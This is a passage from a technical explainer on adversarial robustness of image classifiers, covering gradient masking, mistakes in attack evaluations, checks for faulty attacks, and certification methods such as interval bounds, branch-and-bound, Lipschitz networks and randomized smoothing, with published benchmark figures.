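| Model trained for | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 | L1 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 66.7% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| L2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| L1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |

The first of these had the highest L-infinity index of all 20 models but came 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. On ImageNet the rankings were more similar across norms, and the same three models were near the top in all four.

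Curves can also save computing time, because extra queries can only lower a model's measured curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an old model's curve after 12,000, running the remaining queries on the new model can't raise its curve above the old model's. A different attack might still lower the old model's curve, so the conclusion holds only for the attacks used.

All the attacks in this comparison use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that such attacks don't give a faithful result for a defence that hides its gradients.

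### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a model's gradient doesn't point towards nearby errors, so a gradient attack fails to find them and the model looks more robust than it is.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* traces one case of a zero gradient to rounding. A network that decides whether a voter has marked a bubble gave one image a raw score of 49.2 for "mark" and −48.6 for "no mark". To turn these scores into probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum. The first power is about 3 × 10⁴² times the second, so the computer rounds the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to the difference between these probabilities and the correct answer, which is also 1 and 0. The gradient is zero for every pixel, so PGD has no direction in which to change the image.

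The study attacked 1,000 bubbles that the network had classified correctly. Nobody had added a defence to it.

| L-infinity budget | PGD, cross-entropy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.6% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 16.6% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 16.6% | 64.4% | 0% |

At 255/255 the attacker can replace the image with any other, so the true robust accuracy must be 0%. PGD leaves 16.6%, so the attack is failing. True robust accuracy also cannot rise with the budget, as the figures in the second column do, because a larger ball contains every misclassified input in a smaller one. The attack in the last column uses the correct class's lead in raw scores, here 49.2 − (−48.6) = 97.8. It can reduce this lead step by step because the calculation never rounds it to a constant.

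Masking can also be much harder to notice. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and trained the front network very briefly. It contained none of the components that usually block gradients. The combined model had 91% accuracy without an attack, 88% under PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks, but it was not robust at all. Because the front network barely changed the image, the researchers attacked the combined model with gradients computed from the classifier alone, which reduced accuracy to 0%. Square, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 1%.

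The full AutoAttack would therefore have exposed this model. Boytsov and colleagues then built systems of three such models, with one picked at random for every query, which also made Square much less effective. They tested these systems with Square and the version of AutoAttack for randomized models.

| Three models, one picked at random | No attack | AutoAttack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
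| Ordinary classifiers | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| Adversarially trained classifiers | 94.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

A tester who relied on AutoAttack would have reported a robust accuracy of 90.8%, far above the RobustBench record of 73.71%, for a system whose true figure is at most about 18%. RobustBench's rule against randomness would have kept the system out of the ranking, but many people run AutoAttack on their own models, and in that case the tool only prints a warning.

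### An attack that exceeded its budget

The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence Fort co-invented, involved errors in both directions. The defence makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds random noise, and reads predictions from many layers of the network. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the scores and then uses the third-highest score for each class instead of the average.

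The first attack on it had a stated limit of 8/255 but allowed perturbations of up to 160/255. Each round was a complete PGD attack, but after the first round, the clipping step used the previous round's altered image as x₀ instead of the original.

If the tester made the same mistake on the parts camera, with a budget of 0.11, the total change could reach 0.22 after two rounds and 0.33 after three. Image B, at a distance of 0.117, would fail in the second round, and image A, at 0.300, would fail in the third. The tester would report a robust accuracy of 0% when the true value is 40%.

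Fort found the error after trying to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the size of the perturbation. The results didn't match, so he examined the original code. One of its altered images differed from the unaltered image by 83/255. Fort also argues that some attacks within the proper limit shouldn't count as failures, because they change what people see, as they did for his lecture audience.

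The attackers corrected the error and began working with a second team. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* gives their new results at 8/255, on 100 images from each dataset. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Each row from the fourth onwards adds a change to the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
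| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Build the attack on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over many random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CrossMax was the main source of masking. Its output depends on only a few of the layers' scores at a time, so the gradient carries no information about the others. The attackers made a copy of the defence with a plain average in place of CrossMax, found images that fooled the copy, and then tested those images on the real defence. The random noise also made the gradient different on every run, so averaging the gradient over several runs helped.

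The first attack had made the defence look worse than it was, but the defence's own evaluation had overstated its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 50 percentage points. Fort's figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 doesn't contradict the 13.8%, because he tested a stronger version of the defence and both figures are upper bounds. Both are far below the original scores for those versions.

### Checking the attack

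The following checks can expose a faulty attack, though they can't prove that a good one has found every error.

1. Save the final altered images and use a separate script to measure their distance from the originals and test them on the real model. The attackers adopted this practice for the PGD attack in their revised paper. In the RobustBench example, the program prints a largest change of 0.03137, which is 8/255.

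2. Run the attack with no limit on the perturbation and confirm that accuracy falls to zero. An L-infinity budget of 0.5 is already a severe test, because it lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. A model without randomness then gives the same answer to all of them, so on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, its accuracy can't exceed 10%.

3. Test at several budgets. Accuracy should never rise with the budget. A curve that falls much more slowly than those of similar models is also suspicious, and Boytsov and colleagues saw one in their masked models.

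4. Add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. In the table above, PGD with 500 steps beat AutoAttack before the attackers had adapted it to the defence at all.

5. Run an attack that doesn't use gradients. It should normally do worse than PGD. On one adversarially trained network, for example, Boytsov and colleagues measured 42% accuracy under PGD and 53% under a version that estimated the gradient from the model's outputs. If the attack without gradients does better, the gradients are probably misleading.

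6. Adapt the attack to the defence. Bypass or replace any component that could block the gradient, average over any randomness, and try a loss based on raw scores. Then test the resulting images on the complete defence, because errors on a simplified copy don't count.

7. Try the attack on a model with known errors. The revised paper describes a way to build one, which is to retrain the model's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. The attack used in the defence's original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time, which would have shown that it was too weak before anyone designed a better one.

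## Computing a certificate

A certification program calculates how far the model's score could fall within the ball, and issues a certificate if that isn't far enough to change the label. For the linear parts classifier, one division gave the exact answer. Neural networks need more work, and the methods differ in what they assume about the network, how long they take, and how strong a guarantee they give.

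### Interval bounds

A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows how the simplest method works.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

ReLU is a standard step in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. At the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and the score is 0.3. A positive score gives the label "sound".

This network is small enough to solve by hand. When x₁ is at least x₂, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged and the score simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5, which reaches zero when x₂ falls from 0.4 to 0.25. When x₂ is larger than x₁, h₂ is 0 and the score stays well above zero for changes this small. The label therefore stays the same for any L-infinity budget below 0.15.

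Interval bound propagation works through the network one step at a time, without using this insight, and records the lowest and highest value each quantity could take. With a budget of 0.1, it gives these ranges.

| Quantity | Original value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| h₁ | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| score | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 1.2 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.7 |

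The lowest score is negative, so the method can't certify the input at 0.1. For a general budget ε the lower bound is 0.3 − 4ε, which is positive only below 0.075, half the true limit. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7. No input can produce both values, since h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x₁, but the method treats them as independent.

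For budgets between 0.075 and 0.15, the network is robust but the method cannot certify it, so a network without a certificate may still be robust. When the method does certify a budget, this network is guaranteed to give every input in the ball the same label.

The calculation needs the network's weights and takes about as long as running the network twice. The ranges tend to widen with every layer, and on an ordinary deep network they soon become too wide to prove anything. Cullen and colleagues describe the usual remedy, adding a term to the training loss that penalizes wide ranges.

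### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each unit by two linear functions of x₁ and x₂ instead of two numbers. This gives tighter bounds because the functions reflect how the unit depends on the inputs.

At a budget of 0.1, x₁ − x₂ can't fall below 0, so both ReLUs are linear throughout the ball. The method recovers the formula 2x₂ − 0.5, whose lowest value is 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, and certifies the input.

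At 0.14, x₁ − x₂ can be anything from −0.08 to 0.48, and the graph of the ReLU has a bend at zero. The method replaces the bent graph with the straight line joining its two ends, which lies on or above it:

$$h_2 \le 0.857\,(x_1 - x_2 + 0.08)$$

Putting this into the score gives a lower bound of 0.143x₁ + 1.857x₂ − 0.569. A linear function over a box is lowest at a corner, here (0.46, 0.26), where the bound is −0.02. The true lowest score is 0.02, so the method narrowly fails to certify a box where the score is always positive. The largest budget it can certify for this network is 0.133.

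### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem at the bend. At 0.14 there are two cases.

- If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, the score is 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.02.
- If x₁ − x₂ is below 0, the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.22.

Both are positive, and the two cases together cover the whole ball, so the input is certified. At radius 0.16, the minimum in the first case falls to −0.02, and the program can report an actual misclassified input, such as (0.6, 0.24).

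| Budget | Interval bound | Linear relaxation | Branch-and-bound | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.16 | −0.34 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Branch-and-bound can settle every case for a ReLU network given enough time, but the number of cases can double with each ReLU whose input might change sign inside the ball. Twenty such ReLUs can produce about a million cases, and 300 can produce more than 10⁹⁰. In practice, the linear bounds settle many cases early, and the program splits only those that remain.

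A program can also split the input ranges. Cutting the range of x₁ into ten slices and applying interval bounds to each raises the certified budget from 0.075 to 0.136 but takes ten times the work. Splitting is practical for a controller with five inputs but not for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072, because halving each range would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) call a method "exact" if it always decides whether an error exists, and "conservative" if it may give no answer. Cullen and colleagues use "exact" for any method that doesn't rely on random sampling, including interval bounds. Readers should check which meaning a robustness claim uses.

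### What verification tools can handle

The best public comparison of these programs is an annual competition that began in 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit, often a minute or two. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, scores nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Because one wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones, guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time.

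The competition's main track has 16 sets of problems, which the teams chose by vote, and its extended track has nine. The networks vary widely.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | main |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | main |
| Generating road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | main |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | extended |
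| ImageNet photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | extended |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to certify. The 68-million-parameter image generator is in the main track partly because only five of its inputs vary. The transformers are very small by current standards, classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and are tested with a perturbation budget of just 1/255. Some of the ImageNet problems allow only one pixel to change.

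These are the results for the main track, in order of final place.

| Tool | Claimed proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers, strict rule | Wrong answers, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

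The wrong answers include cases where a tool claimed an error but didn't supply a valid counterexample. The strict rule accepts a counterexample only if it breaks the property on the organisers' computer. The lenient rule allows a shortfall of one millionth, because rounding can make the same input give slightly different outputs on different hardware. Together, the tools gave 62 wrong answers under the strict rule and 495 under the lenient one.

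SobolBox accounts for most of both totals because it samples points across the ball, refines the most extreme ones, and reports a "proof" if it finds no violation. A failed attack doesn't prove that no violation exists, and the developer openly describes the method as unsound. Under the lenient rule, 382 more of its claimed proofs turned out to be false. But the other wrong answers came from tools designed to give real proofs, so a certificate also depends on the program being free of bugs.

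Two sets of problems test for such bugs directly. One contains planted errors that PGD has trouble finding, so any claimed proof is false. The other consists of small networks built from logic puzzles with known answers.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on a GPU. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this design. Its 1,493 proofs don't measure certified accuracy, because the problem setters often removed easy problems. For CIFAR-100, they dropped every image that plain linear relaxation could certify.

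### Lipschitz networks

Another approach is to build the network so that a small change in the input can never cause a large change in the output. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Kr. If the score is f(x), a perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/K can't bring it to zero:

$$\text{certified radius} = \frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

The linear parts classifier has an L2 Lipschitz constant of 5, which is the L2 norm of its weight vector. Image C has a score of 0.9, so its radius is 0.9 / 5 = 0.18, as before.

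With more than two classes, the certified radius depends on the margin, which is the top class's score minus the runner-up's. If the vector of scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1, a perturbation of length r moves it by at most r. The margin shrinks fastest when the top score falls and the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so it can shrink by at most √2 × r. A margin of 0.7 therefore gives a radius of 0.7/√2, or about 0.49.

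The constant for a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, but this product can be far too large. If a method overestimates the constant of each of 32 layers by 10%, the product is about 21 times too large, and the certified radius is too small by the same factor.

The bound is exact for the small ReLU network. Its first layer stretches a perturbation by at most √2, ReLU never stretches one, and the last layer stretches by at most √2, so the product is 2. The certified L2 radius is 0.3 / 2 = 0.15, which equals the true L2 distance to the boundary because the first layer stretches every perturbation by the same factor. Networks built from orthogonal matrices, which preserve every length, avoid most of the overestimate.

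Keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, because an ordinary training step leaves them no longer orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduces this computation by rotating each matrix slightly at every step, which keeps it almost orthogonal, and removing the accumulated error once per pass through the data. The network combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of its internal values by one position, which also preserves length. LipNeXt has up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million.

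The table gives its certified accuracy at each L2 radius. The two ImageNet rows are separate models, each trained for one radius.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 (0.14) | 72/255 (0.28) | 108/255 (0.42) | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million, extra generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
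| ImageNet, 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, 2 billion | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10 without extra data, the larger model is better at the smallest radius but worse at the other two. Hu and colleagues attribute the worse results to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated images removed the problem. On ImageNet, doubling the model from one billion to two billion parameters added only about one percentage point at either radius.

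All three CIFAR-10 radii are below the usual L2 budget of 0.5. At 0.5, the RobustBench leader had 84.97% accuracy under attack, while LipNeXt's best certified accuracy at 0.42 is 55.8%. These are different models, so the 29-point gap combines the accuracy lost by making a network certifiable with errors the attacks may have missed.

A Lipschitz certificate takes one run of the network and involves no randomness. For LipNeXt, it proves that no input change with an L2 norm below the certified radius alters the predicted label. The network must be designed and trained for this purpose, so the method can't produce a useful certificate for an ordinary existing network.

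### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over a network's answers on noisy copies of an input, treating the network as a black box. For images, it usually adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. The network is called the base network, and the "smoothed model" is the rule that gives its majority answer over all possible noise.

Suppose the base network classifies a share p of the noisy copies as "cat". Cohen and colleagues calculate how far that share can fall if an attacker moves the image by a distance r. They do this by finding the worst possible base network. Among all networks that classify noisy copies of the original as "cat" with probability p, the share falls most for a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's move.

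For this worst case, only the noise along the attacker's direction matters, and it has standard deviation σ. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original. After the move it is r closer, and the share of "cat" answers becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

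"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is more than one half, which means that the expression in brackets must be positive. The certified radius is therefore

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% gives 1.16.

The formula can be checked on the parts classifier. With σ = 0.1, the noise gives the score a standard deviation of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Image C's score of 0.9 is 1.8 standard deviations above zero, so p = Φ(1.8) = 96.4%. The certified radius is 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, which equals the exact L2 distance to the decision boundary. For a neural network, the true distance can be larger than the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues prove only that no larger radius follows from p alone.

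### Sampling and the limit on the radius

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. They then put this bound into the formula.

Even if all n copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies, this is 0.99993, which caps the certified radius at about 3.8σ, however robust the model is.

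| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Going from 100,000 copies to a million takes ten times as much computation and raises the cap on the certified radius by 14%. Adding more noise raises the cap with less computation, but it makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has a length of 0.5 × 388 = 194, about a hundred times the largest radius it can certify, and each pixel value typically changes by 127 levels out of 255. The radius is so much shorter than the noise because the noise is spread over 150,528 directions, and only the part along the direction of an attacker's perturbation helps protect against it.

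These are the best results Cohen and colleagues reported on ImageNet, measured on 500 test images.

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | more than 0.5 | – | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% |

The table gives σ = 0.5 for the radius of 2.0 as well, but 100,000 copies can't certify more than 1.91 at that noise level, so the entry must be an error. With only 500 images, each percentage could be off by about four points.

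Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, measured on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At 110 seconds each, 50,000 ImageNet photographs would take about two months. Certification still requires 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input, according to Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. They also show that certified accuracy drops sharply if the base network was not trained on noisy images. The theorem therefore certifies very little for most existing networks, even though it holds for any network.

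Their own method is up to 494 times faster on small devices. It runs the network once, uses the network's slope to estimate how noise would affect the scores, and draws its samples from that estimate. The statistical bound then covers the error from sampling but not the error in the estimate, so the certificate is reliable only if the estimate is accurate. A straight-line estimate is most accurate for small noise, but smoothing uses large noise.

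### Which model the certificate covers

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed model. If a company certifies the majority vote but then runs the base network once on each clean image to save time, the certificate does not cover those predictions.

The deployed system can't take a vote over all possible noise either, so it uses a limited number of noisy copies and abstains, giving no answer, when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25 and a 0.1% error limit, Cohen and colleagues' system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The certification program also abstains if its lower bound on p is one half or less.

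An attacker can make the system abstain without disproving the certificate. A perturbation just inside the certified radius might reduce the share of noisy copies classified correctly to 51%. The smoothed model's answer is still right, as certified, but the system would need about 27,000 copies for an even chance of detecting so narrow a majority. With 100 copies, it would nearly always abstain. The certificate therefore doesn't guarantee that the user gets an answer, which matters if an abstention stops a production line.

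### Why L-infinity radii shrink

Smoothing guarantees an L2 ball, so covering an L-infinity attacker again means dividing the radius by the square root of the number of entries. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the largest L2 radius that smoothing can certify is 1.91, which gives an L-infinity radius of 1.91 / 388, or 1.25 levels out of 255. Certifying the customary budget of four levels would take σ = 1.6, a standard deviation larger than the whole range from black to white.

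Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) prove in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that a different kind of noise can't do much to enlarge the L-infinity radius. They consider a base network that adds up all d pixel values. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, which therefore varies by only σ√d. An attacker who raises every pixel by ε moves the sum by εd, so a change of σ/√d per pixel moves it as much as the noise does. Since the certificate has to hold for every base network with the same vote shares, including this one, the L-infinity radius has to shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

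This applies to any noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels, with a symmetric, continuous distribution. In a two-class problem with a vote of 99%, the bound allows a radius at most about three times the Gaussian one. Uniform noise gives a much smaller L-infinity radius, which shrinks in proportion to 1/d, even though the noise has the same box shape as an L-infinity ball. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) extends the argument to any noise distribution and concludes that, at high enough dimension, the noise needed will overwhelm the image.

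Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger picture of the same scene can tolerate more noise, so the certified L-infinity radius does not always shrink as images get larger. If each pixel of a 56-pixel image becomes a 4-by-4 block in a 224-pixel image, averaging each block reduces the noise by a factor of four, so σ can be four times as large. The L2 radius then grows as fast as √d, and the L-infinity radius stays the same. The L-infinity radius does shrink when the noise level is fixed, which matters most when the extra pixels carry information that averaging would destroy.

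These results also apply only to proofs based solely on the vote shares. A program that analyzes the network's weights, such as α,β-CROWN, can sometimes prove stronger L-infinity guarantees if the network is small enough for it to handle.

### Certain, probable and average guarantees

Interval bounds, branch-and-bound and Lipschitz networks give deterministic guarantees. If the program is correct and issues a certificate, no perturbation in the ball changes the label.

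Smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee for each input. With the usual settings, the program has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate, which allows up to ten false certificates on average over 10,000 test images. This chance comes from the program's random noise, so running it repeatedly on one image and keeping the best result weakens the guarantee. After 100 runs, the chance of a false certificate can be as high as 9.5%.

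Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% error limit unacceptable where security is critical, and object that reducing it would take many more noisy copies. But when the votes are unanimous, lowering the limit from one in a thousand to one in ten million takes only 2.3 times as many copies for the same radius. If the number of copies stays at 100,000, the largest radius that can be certified falls only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Speed is the better argument for Lipschitz networks, because they need one run while smoothing needs thousands.

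*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) presents a two-stage method that reduces the computation needed for smoothing by giving a weaker guarantee.

1. Before deployment, run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled inputs and note which ones it fails to certify. Add noise once to each of these, and set a confidence threshold that they rarely exceed.
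2. In use, add noise to each new input once, and approve the prediction if the network's confidence is above the threshold.

The single noisy run is a proxy for the full certificate. With the default setting, the proxy is guaranteed to accept a prediction that an attacker has changed on at most 5% of inputs on average. The average is over future inputs, the choice of inputs in the first stage, and the noise. The guarantee holds for any perturbation within the budget, but it does not apply to a particular input.

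On ImageNet, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Network runs per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 0.14 | 41.2% | 1 | certain |
| Smoothing, ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 56.1% | 2,000 | probable for each input |
| Proxy, ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 48.5% | 51 | on average over inputs |
| LipNeXt | 1.0 | 22.4% | 1 | certain |
| Smoothing, ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 37% | 100,100 | probable for each input |

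The proxy needs 51 runs because the system still uses 50 to vote on the label. At a radius of 0.5, it falls much further behind full smoothing: it approves 29.0% of inputs, whether or not the label is correct, while full smoothing certifies 54.7%. Zargarbashi and colleagues also offer a version that runs the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve an input. At a radius of 0.14, this version approves about as many inputs as full smoothing, but it takes 829 runs per image.

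The 5% is a share of all inputs, not of the approved ones. If the proxy approves 29% of inputs, the guarantee alone would allow 17% of approvals (5 in 29) to be wrong. The measured rate at that radius was much lower, at 0.26% of all inputs. At a radius of 0.14, it was 2.29%.

An average can also hide a group of inputs on which the proxy fails often, and Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can exceed 5% for some classes. They assume that the original inputs come from the same source as those in the first stage and that the attacker doesn't choose them. Someone auditing a large collection of photographs can reasonably assume this, but the supplier with a crate of cracked parts submits whichever part the proxy is most likely to get wrong. The 5% limit then no longer holds, while a deterministic certificate still covers every part that has one.

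## What a certificate leaves unproved

A certificate proves that a model gives the same answer throughout one set around one input. Image C, which shows the sound part from the production line, has a certified L2 radius of 0.18, so every image closer than that also gets the label "sound". The certificate does not prove that the label is right, that nobody has tampered with the image, that the next image will be just as safe, or that the software in the factory behaves as the proof describes.

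### A certified answer can be wrong

Researchers certify test images that nobody has altered and whose correct labels they know. For a correctly labelled image, the certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In use, nobody knows the correct label, and someone may already have altered the image. Cullen, Montague and colleagues therefore describe the radius more narrowly, as a bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. If the image is itself an attack, that nearest input may be the clean original.

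Suppose the supplier has a cracked part whose image is (0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5). The image's score is −0.8, so the classifier correctly labels it "cracked", and its L2 distance to the boundary is 0.8 / 5 = 0.16. The supplier touches up the part so that the image becomes about (0.47, 0.36, 0.34, 0.57), an L2 change of 0.34. The score is now 0.9, the label is "sound", and the certified radius is 0.18, the same as image C's.

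The certificates for both images of the cracked part are valid. Two certified balls with different labels can't overlap, so the supplier had to change the image by at least 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.34. But someone who sees only the second image and its radius can't tell that the image was altered.

The certificate helps against a weaker supplier. If nobody can change an image by more than 0.15, the original must lie inside the ball of radius 0.18 around the image that arrives. The model would have given the original the same label, so the alteration didn't change the label. The label may still be wrong, because the model may misclassify the original too.

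The extreme case is again a classifier that ignores its input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues describe one that outputs a fixed label with probability 0.75. Randomized smoothing would certify that label for every possible input at a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.67σ.

### Large radii on altered images

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an attacker can alter an image so that a certified model gives it both a wrong label and a large certified radius. Their attack required large changes to the image, but Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, achieved the same result on ImageNet with much smaller changes.

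| Image and attack | Radius before | L2 size of the change | Radius for the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image, 2020 attack | 0.40 | 13.28 | 1.14 |
| First image, newer attack | 0.40 | 4 | 1.23 |
| Second image, 2020 attack | 0.58 | 12.94 | 1.23 |
| Second image, newer attack | 0.58 | 6 | 1.23 |

A change of length 4 is a third larger than the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0. The program used 1,000 noisy copies per certificate, and 1.23 is the largest radius that 1,000 copies can certify at σ = 0.5. If σ was 0.5, every noisy copy got the same wrong label.

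For each model and noise level, Vo and colleagues attacked 100 images that the model had classified correctly. Against a group of three networks at σ = 0.25, the newer attack succeeded on nearly all images when any wrong result counted, and the older one on about 40%. When the attacker had to obtain a certificate for one chosen wrong label, the rates were over 80% and just over 20%. The chosen-label figures are better evidence because the other measure counts as a success every image that is no longer certified with its original label, including those on which the model abstains. Success rates for chosen labels were lower at higher noise levels. A defence that removes noise with an image generator before classifying resisted best, but the attack still succeeded on 30% to 100% of images, depending on the size of the change.

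The paper calls the changes imperceptible, but its survey doesn't test that because participants never compared the altered images with the originals. They saw two altered images, one from each attack, and chose the one that looked more natural. They picked the newer attack's image 58% to 74% of the time.

Both papers stress that the certificates are valid. In every row of the table, the original lies well outside the certified ball. But a large radius is not a reliable sign that an image is genuine. Cullen, Montague and colleagues say that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they lie near a boundary, but that no theory supports this. On a single smoothed network, the altered images' radii often matched or exceeded the originals'. Cullen, Montague and colleagues conclude that the only reliable signal is a missing certificate.

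### When the correct labels are known

Certified accuracy already includes correctness, because it counts only inputs that the model answers correctly. Early work also stated its results as bounds on wrong answers. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push their network's error on the MNIST test set above 35%.

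The reply is right about certified accuracy but not about the share of inputs with a certificate, which some papers also report. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives both figures for six networks. HIGGS is a physics dataset with two classes, and the EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters.

| Dataset | Certified | Certified and correct | Share of certificates on wrong answers |
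|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.4% | 0.4% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 79.5% | 4.9% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.8% | 71.3% | 8.4% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.2% | 75.4% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| HIGGS | 82.9% | 62.7% | 24.4% |

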